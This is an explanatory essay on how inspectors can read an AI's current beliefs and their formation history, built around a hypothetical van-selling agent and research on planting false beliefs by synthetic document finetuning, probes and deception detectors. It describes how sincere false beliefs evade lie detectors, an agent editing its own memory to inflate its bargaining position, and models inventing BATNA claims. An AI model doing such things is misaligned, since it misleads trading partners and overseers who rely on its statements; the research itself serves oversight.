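# Inspecting how an AI's belief was formed, and what that does to the credibility of a false one

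## What inspectors look at, and how a false belief can pay

Researchers can examine an AI system in ways they cannot examine a person. They can record the numbers inside it while it works, run it again on altered inputs and, if its maker kept the files, search its training data. Much of this work aims to catch lies, meaning statements the system does not believe. A system that believes something false is not lying when it states that belief, so a search for lies will not flag it. The false belief can then benefit the system, because people and other AI systems respond to what an AI believes, sometimes in ways that favor it. How long this advantage lasts may depend on whether they can find out where the belief came from.

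### A seller that overrates its alternatives

Suppose an AI agent is selling a delivery van for a small firm. A dealer will pay $8,000 for the van at any time, and nobody else has offered more, but the agent sincerely believes that other buyers would pay $10,000. *PieArena* (2026), which ranks language models as negotiators, defines a party's BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement") as the value of its best outside option, meaning the best result it can get without the deal on the table. The firm's real BATNA is $8,000, but the agent believes it is $10,000.

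The van is worth $12,000 to the buyer, whose software can read the seller agent's internals. Suppose such deals settle halfway between the least the seller will take and the most the buyer will pay. An agent with accurate beliefs would get (8,000 + 12,000) / 2 = $10,000. The mistaken agent gets (10,000 + 12,000) / 2 = $11,000. The buyer checks for a bluff and finds none, so the firm gains $1,000 from its agent's error.

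The error can also lose the firm money. If the van is worth only $9,000 to the buyer, any price between $8,000 and $9,000 would suit both sides, but the agent turns them all down. The firm then gets the dealer's $8,000 when it could have had $8,500. With these two kinds of buyer, the false belief pays on average if more than a third of buyers are keen. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) finds the same trade-off in a model of international disputes, where irrational toughness wins better bargains but causes more inefficient conflict.

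The figures are invented, but the setting is plausible. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents represented both buyers and sellers in a week-long classified marketplace among the company's San Francisco employees. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. The buyer's ability to read its counterpart is the speculative part. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents could in theory read one another's code, but that this has yet to find a practical use.

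### What counts as a belief

Philosophers and computer scientists still dispute whether language models have beliefs. *Truthful AI* (2021) separated an AI's beliefs from its statements and from the facts, but left open which beliefs, if any, a system like GPT-3 had. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) set the dispute aside and ask whether an observer can predict what a model will do next by assuming it has a belief. They treat belief as a single hidden quantity reflected, with some noise, in every answer and decision. For the most capable models, this assumption predicts behavior well.

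As a working definition, an AI believes a claim to the extent that it states the claim when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, uses the claim in other tasks, and represents the claim internally the way it represents things it takes to be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on statements. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives to a factual question when under no pressure to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) adds use and internal representation, and also tests whether the belief survives argument. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven, even if nobody has mentioned cakes.

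In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue for looking inside a model to find its beliefs. Economists find out what a person believes by offering bets, but a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, see every number in its computation. They usually read those numbers with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to detect, say, whether the model treats a statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein count what a probe finds as belief-like only so far as it meets four conditions. It must be accurate on matters the model ought to know, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and in use when the model produces its output. The accuracy condition allows for false beliefs as long as the model has a background of true ones. It would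 be hard to credit a van agent with any beliefs about vans if it were wrong about everything.

An AI can meet some parts of the definition of belief without meeting others, so an inspector (an overseer, trading partner or other AI that examines an AI and then decides how to respond to it) should check each part. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which an agent in a simple text maze correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and went that way anyway. The van agent fully believes in its $10,000 alternative if it gives that figure to its own employer, enters it in the firm's cash forecast, turns down $9,500, and has matching internal activity. If it quotes $10,000 and then takes $8,500, the buyer has good reason to doubt that it believes the figure.

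A *sincere distortion* is a false belief that a system both holds and acts on. A *feigned belief* is a claim that the system states without believing it. Ren and colleagues draw the same line when they define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and is made so that the listener will accept it, and inaccuracy as a false belief. By their measure, the van agent is inaccurate but honest. Feigned versions of its claim already exist. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a study of language models as bargainers, reports that some of them, especially GPT-o4-mini, made up claims about their BATNA. A buyer who can compare an agent's statements with its beliefs can catch feigned claims, but not sincere distortions.

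### Reading the belief and reading its history

*Current-state inspection* means finding out what a model believes now, from its behavior or its internal activity. *Formation inspection* means finding out how the model came to believe it. Asking a model how it formed a belief is still current-state inspection. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes a related point about research on lying. A model's later answer to an easier question shows what it favors at that later time, but does not establish what it believed when it gave an earlier answer. A model's own explanations also don't offer privileged access to the process behind its output. If the buyer asks the van agent why it expects $10,000, the answer is another present-day output, which may or may not match the real history.

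Inspecting how a belief was formed can reveal three kinds of information. The first is the training history, meaning which documents the model learned from, in what order, and what edits its makers made afterwards. For the van agent, this might be a file of sale reports, genuine or invented. The second is self-modification, where the agent changed its own weights, stored memories or standing instructions. The third is the incentives, or what the training process rewarded. A firm that scored its agent purely on sale price would have encouraged stubbornness without mentioning rival offers.

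The *formation record* is whatever evidence survives of how a belief was formed, in outside documents or inside the model. Hammond and colleagues mention tools that could supply parts of it: model cards, which describe how a developer produced a model; reward reports, for systems that keep learning; and cryptographic signatures that could prove a particular training run took place.

### Two routes to a gain

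On the *persuasion route*, a false belief is useful because the inspector comes to share it. The buyer inspects the van agent, finds that it really does expect to get $10,000 elsewhere, assumes that it has seen the market, and concludes that such offers exist. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) makes an evolutionary argument for this route, based on the biologist Robert Trivers's idea that people hide the truth from themselves to hide it better from others. It argues that an agent that reports its beliefs accurately can still leave humans deceived.

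On the *commitment route*, a false belief can pay even if the inspector doesn't accept it. Suppose the buyer has phoned around and knows that $8,000 is the best offer in town. It also knows that the agent will refuse anything under $10,000, and the van is worth $12,000 to the buyer. Even at $11,000, the buyer does better than it would by walking away. The false belief pays because the buyer adapts to what the agent will do. In *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, Heifetz and Segev (2004) studied a human version, in which people grow tougher when they have to make a stand against someone. They argue that when the opponent can observe that toughness, the opponent adjusts to it, which can raise the biased bargainer's real payoff.

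Hammond and colleagues define a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action that is impossible or costly to abandon, and call it credible when others believe the actor will follow through. A sincere distortion can have much the same effect without a contract or penalty. The agent turns down $9,500 because it believes that is a bad price. But only the belief makes it refuse, so anyone who could correct the belief would free the agent to accept less.

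Some false beliefs can benefit their holder by only one of these routes. An AI that wrongly believes it would never act against its overseers gains extra freedom only if the overseers share that belief. Overseers who see that the belief is false have no reason to adapt to it, since the AI's future conduct will not match it. In the van sale, by contrast, both routes lead to the same $11,000, so the price alone is not enough to tell which one the buyer took.

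Suppose the buyer discovers that someone trained the agent to believe in the $10,000 offers. This damages the belief's credibility if the training would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. For example, the firm might have trained the agent on thousands of invented reports of vans selling for $10,000. The buyer learns nothing just from the fact that the belief came from training, since nearly all of the agent's beliefs did.

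If a false belief is meant to work by persuading the buyer, discovering that it came from invented reports removes the buyer's reason to accept it. Suppose the buyer at first puts the chance of a real $10,000 offer at 30%, and an agent that learned from honest market data would believe in the offer 90% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it didn't. Finding the belief in that agent raises the buyer's estimate to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. An agent trained on invented reports would hold the belief whether or not the offer existed, so finding it should leave the estimate at 30%. Arguably the estimate should fall, because a firm with a real $10,000 offer would have had little reason to invent one.

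On the commitment route, the same finding doesn't change the buyer's forecast, because the agent will still refuse $9,500. The buyer may even become more certain of that. Slocum and colleagues studied synthetic document finetuning, which implants a belief by further training a model on many generated documents that take the claim for granted. When they told a model that its training had taught it something false and asked for its real view, its belief in the implanted claim fell only slightly. The finding does give the buyer a reason to be angry, and perhaps a reason to call the owner of the firm, who knows about the $8,000. Whether either reason should change what the buyer pays is harder to settle than whether it should believe the agent.

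### Where a false belief can come from

The van agent might have acquired its belief in four ways. It may have made an honest error because it learned from last year's prices and the market has since fallen.

Reward may produce a false belief that nobody chose. If the firm trains many versions of the agent and keeps those that bring in the most money, the versions that overrate their alternatives may hold out longer and earn more. The population in Heifetz and Segev's model changes in much this way. Biases that do better become more common, and under a broad class of bargaining rules the population ends up moderately tough. *Scheming AIs* (2023) raises a more troubling version. Once developers can detect lies inside a model, selection may favor systems that believe they are aligned with human wishes, whether or not they are. It therefore advises against training on lie detectors and suggests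 keeping them for testing.

The maker may choose the false belief, as with the invented sale reports. Herrmann and Levinstein say that whoever controls a model's training data and prompts could in principle trick it into terrible beliefs, and they compare the controller's position to that of Descartes's deceiving demon.

Lastly, the system itself may choose the false belief. An agent that can edit its memory or its training data might notice that confident sellers get better prices and load itself with inflated reports. This is the most speculative of the four, and it is odd because the agent must know the truth when it makes the choice but no longer know it when it bargains.

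Inspecting the agent's current state may not distinguish the four cases, because its answers, refusals and internal activity could look alike in all of them. A buyer who relied on that inspection alone would then pay $11,000 every time. A buyer who can also read the formation record has to decide whether the agent's belief is still any evidence about the market and, if it isn't, whether to pay the extra $1,000 anyway.

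## Reading what a model believes now

Slocum and colleagues planted false beliefs in models, then tested how the models used those beliefs, how well the beliefs withstood argument, and how the models represented them internally. Because the researchers knew which false claim each model had acquired, they could also judge how far to trust each test.

### Planting a false belief

The researchers wrote 24 false claims and sorted them by how badly they clashed with what a model would already know. Nine were egregious contradictions of basic science or history, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air. Five concerned events before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. One of these was that Kansas voters approved a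 2022 amendment to remove abortion rights, which they actually rejected. The other five concerned events after the cutoff, for example that the Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024. For each claim, the researchers prepared several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with supporting detail and consequences.

They then tried three ways of getting a claim into a model, usually Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one claim at a time. The first, prompting, leaves the model's weights unchanged. Another model wrote 20 persuasive sets of standing instructions, and the researchers kept the most effective. The second, mechanistic editing, changes the weights in one small place. They used AlphaEdit, which is meant to find a layer that holds an association, such as the one between baking cakes and 350°F, and change the temperature to 450°F while leaving other knowledge intact.

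Synthetic document finetuning needs far more text. A language model wrote 40,000 documents consistent with the false claim, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers then trained Llama on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages, and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, made Llama less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. Generating the documents for one claim cost about $80, which a firm could easily afford if it wanted to give its van agent false confidence.

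### Using the claim in other tasks

A model that has only memorized a sentence may repeat it when asked directly but not use it in other tasks. Slocum and colleagues therefore set tasks in which the claim mattered but did not appear. Some were practical jobs, like the oven code mentioned earlier. Some asked about a consequence, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs. Others called for a rough estimate that would differ if the claim were true, such as a bakery's oven maintenance budget. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the false version of the world or the true one, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous answers.

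Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on these tasks, though less well on the egregious claims, and mechanistic editing mostly failed. Some of the planted beliefs affected answers on distantly related topics. A model trained on the inverse cube law changed its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Another, trained to believe that traders unconsciously favor prices at Fibonacci ratios, advised a university to add neuroscience to its finance degree and cited the invented researcher behind the idea.

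How deeply a model believed the claim depended largely on how varied its training documents were. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description affirmed the claim in direct questioning about as often as a model trained on varied documents, but it did much worse on the indirect tasks. A buyer who only asks the van agent about rival offers could therefore mistake a shallow belief for a deep one.

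### Holding the claim under challenge

A model can also use a claim because its instructions tell it to, so the researchers challenged the models. The system prompt mentioned earlier, which warned of false training, began "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked for an answer from common sense and first principles. It barely changed the beliefs of the models trained on synthetic documents, but it substantially reduced belief in the prompted models. On the Kansas claim, the trained model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model switched and said that voters had defeated it.

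The researchers first trained some models on paraphrases of a public blog post about synthetic document finetuning, then used the technique to plant false claims in them. These models believed the claims as firmly as models that hadn't been trained on the post.

In another test, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions that followed from the claim. Prompted models often conceded, while the trained models mostly kept their position and often tried to persuade the other model. Extra reasoning also made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, reversed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, even when encouraged to look for contradictions. The researchers suggest that current training may give models no incentive to question their deeply held beliefs, in which case later models trained differently might do better.

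The egregious claims were less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find errors in a passage that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Whether that model "believes" the claim depends on which test the inspector runs, so an inspector should run several.

One experiment separates belief from pretense especially well. The researchers told an ordinary model to pretend that a false claim was true, and it gave the false answer at a high rate on many of the usual questions. In situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, it gave the false answer much less often than the trained model did, at least for subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff. A model has more reason to drop a pretense when the stakes are high, so a buyer might learn more from watching the van agent turn down a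 good offer than from questioning it.

A later study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), tried to produce beliefs as strong as those from finetuning using a prompt alone. It trained models on a few hundred synthetic documents per claim and put each document's claim in a tagged block of the instructions. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still abandoned the resulting beliefs under repeated objections. Beliefs held up better in separate models that were each trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim.

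Slocum and colleagues found that larger models believed the false claims at least as strongly as smaller ones, in families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4.1, the most capable family they tried, readily adopted the false claims. They leave open whether this will hold for much more capable systems.

### How a probe reads a belief

All the tests so far depend on a model's statements or actions. A probe uses the model's activations, the list of numbers that each layer produces for every word or word fragment the model processes.

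To train one, Slocum and colleagues built 200 true and false statements from DBpedia, a public database of facts. Each statement assigned something, such as a Colombian airline, to a right or a wrong category. They ran the statements through the model, recorded the activations at layer 35 on the final token, and fitted a logistic regression. The regression learns a weight for each number in the list, plus a constant, and turns them into a probability:

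p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. A statement with a score w·h + b of 2 gets a probability of about 0.88. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a statement's activations lie.

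A probe's accuracy is the share of statements it classifies correctly, and guessing would get about 50% on an even mix of true and false. Accuracy is informative only on statements left out of training, preferably on other subjects or in another format. Even then, high accuracy means only that some direction in the activations separates the true statements from the false ones, and the model may not use that direction when it answers a question. The labels also record what is true, which approximates what the model believes only because models are usually right about simple facts.

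If a model has been given the false belief that cakes bake at 450°F, a probe that reads belief correctly should classify that claim as true, which is an error if the inspector scores the probe against the facts. Slocum and colleagues therefore counted how often the probe classified the planted version of a claim as true and the original version as false. This happened often after both prompting and synthetic document finetuning, except for the most egregious claims.

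The prompted models' high scores are worrying because those models dropped their claims under pressure. An inspector who took only one probe reading would have mistaken a shallow belief for a firm one. When the researchers repeated the measurement with the warning about false finetuning in place, the prompted models' scores fell further than the trained models' did.

The probe's scores also depended on the format of the statements. On chat-style exchanges, it gave high false-belief scores even to the unedited model, so a high score there is weak evidence of what the training did.

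### Disbelief or traces of synthetic text

The standard probe shows whether the model represents a planted claim more like a truth or more like a falsehood, but it could miss a subtler difference between planted and genuine knowledge. To look for one, the researchers planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, with the planted falsehoods labeled as false, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. They call this an adversarial probe because it is trained specifically to find a direction that exposes the planted falsehoods.

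The table sets its results beside those of the earlier tests, for claims planted with synthetic documents.

| Kind of claim | Number of claims | Belief under challenge | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Mostly held | Missed all of them |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Mostly held | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Mostly held | Detected |
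| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Often gave way | Detected |

A probe might sort the claims correctly by picking up on the many differences between the synthetic documents and ordinary text, or on the model having seen those documents late in training. Its success therefore doesn't show that the model secretly knows the detected claims are false.

The planted true claims, which the researchers produced with the same pipeline as the false ones, were a control for this. A probe that responded only to synthetic training would have classified them as false, but this one classified them accurately. When the researchers left the true claims out of the probe's training, it caught more of the planted falsehoods about events before the cutoff, though two of the five still largely passed as genuine. So the finetuning does leave a trace, and a probe will use it if the training data allow.

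The control isn't conclusive, because the documents about false claims may have had quirks of their own. The researchers broke a similar probe down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into often interpretable components. Some components responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, as one would expect if the model doubted the claims. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to how normal something was. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text and often presented their claim as unexpected but true, and the researchers suspect that the probe relied on this. A model could store a claim as surprising and still believe it completely, so they caution that a probe that can pick out a planted claim has not necessarily detected disbelief.

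The van agent's belief would probably be among the hardest to detect. Nothing in basic world knowledge rules out a $10,000 offer for a van, so the belief resembles the claims about recent events, all of which got past the adversarial probe. Those claims were easier to get past it, though, because the researchers had picked surprising real events, and even the unedited model often leaned toward the false versions. Even so, a claim planted for gain is likely to be plausible and hard to check, and the probes did worst on claims of that kind.

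### The limits of deception detectors

Much of the work on reading models' internals aims to detect deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers cannot yet show that such detectors work, because they lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They are mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone else a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

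It is hard to tell deliberate deception from a learned response. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be misleading its owner on purpose, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice, and Smith and colleagues think it is probably giving a learned response without trying to make Alice believe anything. To find out, an observer has to vary the situation and see whether the behavior depends on what the other party believes.

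Role-play also makes a model's false statements harder to interpret. In one scenario from Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it to guess the job of the person who wrote such prompts, it very often named AI safety researchers or AI engineers. A false statement in that setting may be weak evidence about whether the model would deceive a real overseer.

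Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to talk it out of this without strong evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, models nearly always dropped the act when told they could stop role-playing. They think the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, a test that assumed Gemini still believed it was Gemini would have wrongly counted its sincere claim to be Qwen as a lie.

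The authors had hoped to avoid these problems by planting a known belief with synthetic documents and taking it as given. They concluded that this doesn't work, because checking whether the model holds the planted belief requires the same tests as checking any other belief. They add that how well a belief holds up across contexts probably depends mostly on its content rather than its origin.

They are more hopeful about agents that act in the world. An observer who knows what someone wants and what they do can often infer what they believe. A chatbot's goals are unclear, and its only actions are words. The van agent has a plain goal and can turn down real money, so its beliefs are easier to infer, though a buyer would still need to rule out that training had made it stubborn regardless of what it believed.

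Even with perfect labels, a detector can work on new kinds of lies only if different kinds of lies have something in common. Interrogating people works, to the extent that it does, because liars tend to be under stress. Nobody knows whether language models show a similar sign when they lie.

Several 2026 studies address these problems. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* examines detectors that fail under role-play or rely on spurious correlations. *Did you lie?* evaluates detectors on models of different sizes and on models whose beliefs the researchers have verified. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* argues for probes that target particular kinds of deception.

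### Why a sincere distortion passes

Because intent is so hard to establish, some researchers try to detect lying regardless of motive. They still need a way to establish what the model believes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) includes a case study that trains probes on labeled conversations. In each one, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the model is instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The study labels a conversation "lie" if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. It then scores each probe on other kinds of lie to see whether the probe has learned to detect lying in general or only the type it was trained on.

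Suppose the buyer runs a version of this test on the van agent, first asking a neutral question about what other buyers would pay. A bluffing agent answers $8,000, then claims $10,000 when it bargains, and the mismatch exposes the lie. The sincerely mistaken agent answers $10,000 both times. It isn't withholding a true answer that it gives elsewhere, so the correct label for its claim is "honest", even though the claim is false.

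A better detector would not change this, because a probe that matched these labels perfectly would pass the mistaken agent every time. An imperfect one would flag it only by accident. Smith and colleagues accept the same limit when they discuss detecting known falsehoods. They wouldn't expect a detector to flag any wrong answers a model gives about events after its training data stop, because the model has no contrary belief to find.

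## Reading how the belief was formed

A buyer can establish that the van agent really expects $10,000 elsewhere without learning how it came to expect that. Some of the evidence is in the model's weights, because training changes them and some of those changes show when the model was trained and on what. The rest is in whatever training logs, data files, saved copies of the weights and scoring rules the firm kept. A buyer with access to the model can study its weights even if the firm refuses to share its files.

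### When the model learned something

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, tested whether a language model's activations show when it learned something. They took 16,000 famous people from a database and replaced each name with a random string, so that the model could not draw on what it already knew about them. They divided the people into six groups and trained Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about their birth dates, occupations and similar facts, one group after another, with five passes through each. They then asked the model about each random name in a format not used in training and recorded its activations.

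When the researchers averaged the activations for each group and plotted the six averages on a suitable plane, the averages fell on a nearly straight line in the order of training. The line pointed in roughly the same direction in four separate training runs. The researchers suspect that this direction already existed in the model before they started.

They then trained probes to tell two groups apart and tested each probe on people left out of its training. The probes were more than 90% accurate at distinguishing the earliest group from the latest, but did worse on neighboring groups, especially old ones. In a separate experiment with only two training stages, the researchers trained the model further to say which stage a name came from. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the names left out of that further training, where guessing would get 50%. This shows that a model can learn to report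 the information, but not that it uses that information in ordinary work.

The signal mostly tracks how recently the model trained on a subject. When the researchers repeated an earlier group as a seventh stage, its average moved to the "most recent" end of the line. Giving one group fifteen passes instead of five also pushed it further toward the recent end, so heavy training can look like recent training. The researchers then gave the model 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together. Nothing in this training reinforced the original order, and accuracy at telling the earliest group from the latest fell to about 63%, which is still better than chance. They acknowledge that recency alone doesn't easily explain this, since by then the model had seen every group equally recently. The size of the activations and the model's confidence did not explain the effect either.

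The signal is also coarse. In another test, the researchers included every person in both stages but asked different questions in each. Probes correctly identified which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and could no longer do so after mixed training. An inspector might therefore learn that the van agent studied rival offers late in its training, but not which report convinced it.

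That finding would be weak evidence about a firm's honesty. Firms that plant a belief may well do it late in training, but honest firms also add fresh prices late. Suppose that all dishonest firms and 80% of honest ones train on prices late, and that the probe is right 90% of the time. It then reads "late" for 90% of the dishonest firms' agents and for 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the honest ones. A buyer who began at even odds should then put the chance of a planted belief at only 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.74), or about 55%. With a probe that is right 63% of the time, the chance is 52%.

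The experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and rather artificial data, and nobody has shown that the same encoding appears in models trained from scratch. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also suggest that some techniques could make a newly inserted belief look old.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A firm that builds its agent on a public model gives the buyer something to compare it with. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after finetuning on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They recorded the activations at a middle layer for the first five tokens and took the difference at each position:

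δ = h(finetuned) − h(original)

They averaged δ over all the samples and read it in two ways. First, they used Patchscope, an existing technique that turns a set of activations into the words most closely associated with them. For a model that had acquired a love of cats, the list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Second, they amplified the average δ and added it to the model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. When they asked the cat model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about a cozy cat coffee. The text they had used to measure δ had nothing to do with cats.

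To measure how much this reveals, they gave the readings to a GPT-5 agent, let it send up to five prompts to both versions of the model, and asked it to work out what the finetuning had been for. Across 33 finetuned models, 20 of which held false facts from synthetic documents, the agent identified the broad aim 91% of the time and gave a detailed and accurate description 30% of the time. An agent that could only chat with the models, even with 50 prompts, identified the broad aim 39% of the time and gave a detailed and accurate description 1% of the time.

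Knowing the broad aim of the training would help a buyer less than knowing its content. The aim might be described as "extra training on used-van prices", which would be true of almost any agent that sells vans. The activation differences seldom revealed the content.

The traces also weakened sharply when ordinary web text was mixed in with the finetuning documents. The researchers think the traces arise because every finetuning document shares a theme, so the model learns to keep that theme active all the time. With equal amounts of web text and finetuning documents, the agents' average grades no longer rose above the level for naming the general topic. The mixing also made one small Llama model learn the false facts less well, but the other two models lost much less. Slocum and colleagues used the same one-to-one mix, so a firm following their recipe would unintentionally hide much of this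 evidence. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, get more detail with less access. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, needs only the probabilities that the original and finetuned models assign to each possible next token. It leaves out the usual chat formatting and starts the text with nothing, or with a single word such as "The" or "In". It then builds a continuation one token at a time, scoring each candidate token x by

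score(x) = (1 + β) log p(x, finetuned) − β log p(x, original)

The constant β sets how strongly the method exaggerates the difference between the two models. With the default, β = 1, a token's chance of selection is proportional to its finetuned probability squared, divided by its original probability. Suppose both models give "the" a 20% chance, while "10,000" has a 4% chance in the finetuned model and 0.1% in the original. Ordinary sampling from the finetuned model would pick "the" five times as often as "10,000". The adjusted weights are 0.2 for "the" and 1.6 for "10,000", so the method picks "10,000" eight times as often as "the". To keep the text readable, the method also excludes any token that has a very low probability in the finetuned model.

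The researchers applied contrastive decoding to 20 models with facts planted by the synthetic document pipeline. They drew 50 continuations from each model, a language model summarized them, and a grader scored how well the summary matched the planted claims on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 4 required at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms. Contrastive decoding averaged 4 or better on 16 of the 20 models, while activation differences averaged 2.42 overall. Contrastive decoding recovered drug names, vote counts and physical measurements. It also did well on models finetuned on real reasoning datasets, including one trained on four of them at once.

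The method unexpectedly revealed a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who kept appearing in the output, as a cake researcher in one model and the chair of a drug-approval committee in another. The language model that wrote the training documents had reused her across unrelated subjects. For four of the five subjects, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents. The words "unprecedented" and "groundbreaking" also recurred, which fits the surprised tone that Slocum and colleagues noticed in their synthetic text. In six of the 20 summaries, the language model that wrote them concluded unprompted that the training data was artificial.

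If a van agent cited Dr. Rodriguez as an authority on used vans, the buyer would have good reason to think that a machine had written the sale reports. The reports could still be true, because a firm could use a language model to turn real sales records into readable text. How often she appears in the outputs is also a poor guide to how often she appeared in the documents. On the cake subject, she appeared in 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the outputs.

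### Reading the weights without a comparison

A buyer may have no earlier version to compare with, because the firm built its model from scratch or won't say which model it started from. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, trained a second network to recognize finetuning from the weights alone. They trained 4,000 small language models on Shakespeare and finetuned half of them on Wikipedia, changing only a random selection of each model's weight matrices. The second network distinguished finetuned models from untouched ones with about 86% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Another version predicted whether finetuning had changed each individual weight, with about 95% accuracy, though a simple method got 76% because most weights had not changed.

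The detector learned from thousands of labeled examples, all with the same starting text and the same finetuning text. A buyer would have nothing like that for commercial agents, and the researchers call their tasks small-scale proxies for auditing. A positive result would also show only that someone had altered the model, not what it had learned.

| Method | What the inspector needs | Largest model tested | What it can recover |
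|---|---|---|---|
| Training-order probe (Krasheninnikov and colleagues) | Activations, and subjects whose training order is known | 8 billion parameters | Roughly how recently and heavily the model trained on a subject |
| Activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | Activations of the model and its earlier version | 32 billion | The subject of the finetuning, sometimes details |
| Contrastive decoding (Brzozowski and colleagues) | Full output probabilities of both versions | 32 billion | Names, numbers and procedures from the training text |
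| Weight-based detector (Wolanowsky and colleagues) | The weights, and many labeled example models | 5 million | Whether finetuning took place, and which weights it changed |

A capable language model may not reliably identify what a network learned from, even when given all its weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on small image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters. Claude received every weight as text and had no tools. It correctly named CIFAR-10, a well-known set of animal and vehicle photographs, as the training data for two networks. But it also named CIFAR-10 for three networks that had learned from photographs of fast food, and it described a 99.57%-accurate classifier of satellite images as a classifier of animal photos.

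In the most telling test, Ahmed took a CIFAR-10 network and moved its vehicle categories to different output positions. The network worked as well as before. Claude correctly found that four outputs formed a group, but then named the categories according to the standard CIFAR-10 order and was wrong about all nine category pairs it interpreted. It had found some real structure in the weights and taken the meaning from its memory of the dataset. This shows that a correct guess about training data may not come from the weights at all. Ahmed ran most tests once and on one model, so a language model might still be able to do better.

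An inspector who knows that the agent sells vans could guess, without examining it, that it trained on vehicle sale reports. Before relying on such a reading, a buyer should test the inspector on agents whose training the buyer already knows, including some with an unexpected history.

### Proving what went into training

The firm's own files could settle questions that the weights leave open, provided the firm has not altered them. One safeguard is to hash the files. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a scheme in which a developer hashes the parts of its training procedure, including the data and the order in which the model saw them, combines the hashes, and signs the result. The developer can later reveal some of the parts, and a checker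 can confirm that they match the signature. A firm that signed a file of invented sale reports could not later swap in genuine ones.

A signature fixes the developer's account but doesn't make it true, so the checker also needs to know that the listed data would produce these weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), on verifying rules for large training runs, relies on the fact that training is nearly deterministic once the settings, the random seed and the data order are fixed. A developer can therefore keep a transcript of the settings, the sequence of data and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The checker picks some stretches of the run, repeats each one from a saved checkpoint using the listed data, and sees whether it arrives at the next checkpoint. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. The main obstacle is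 that developers are unlikely to hand over their data, weights and settings.

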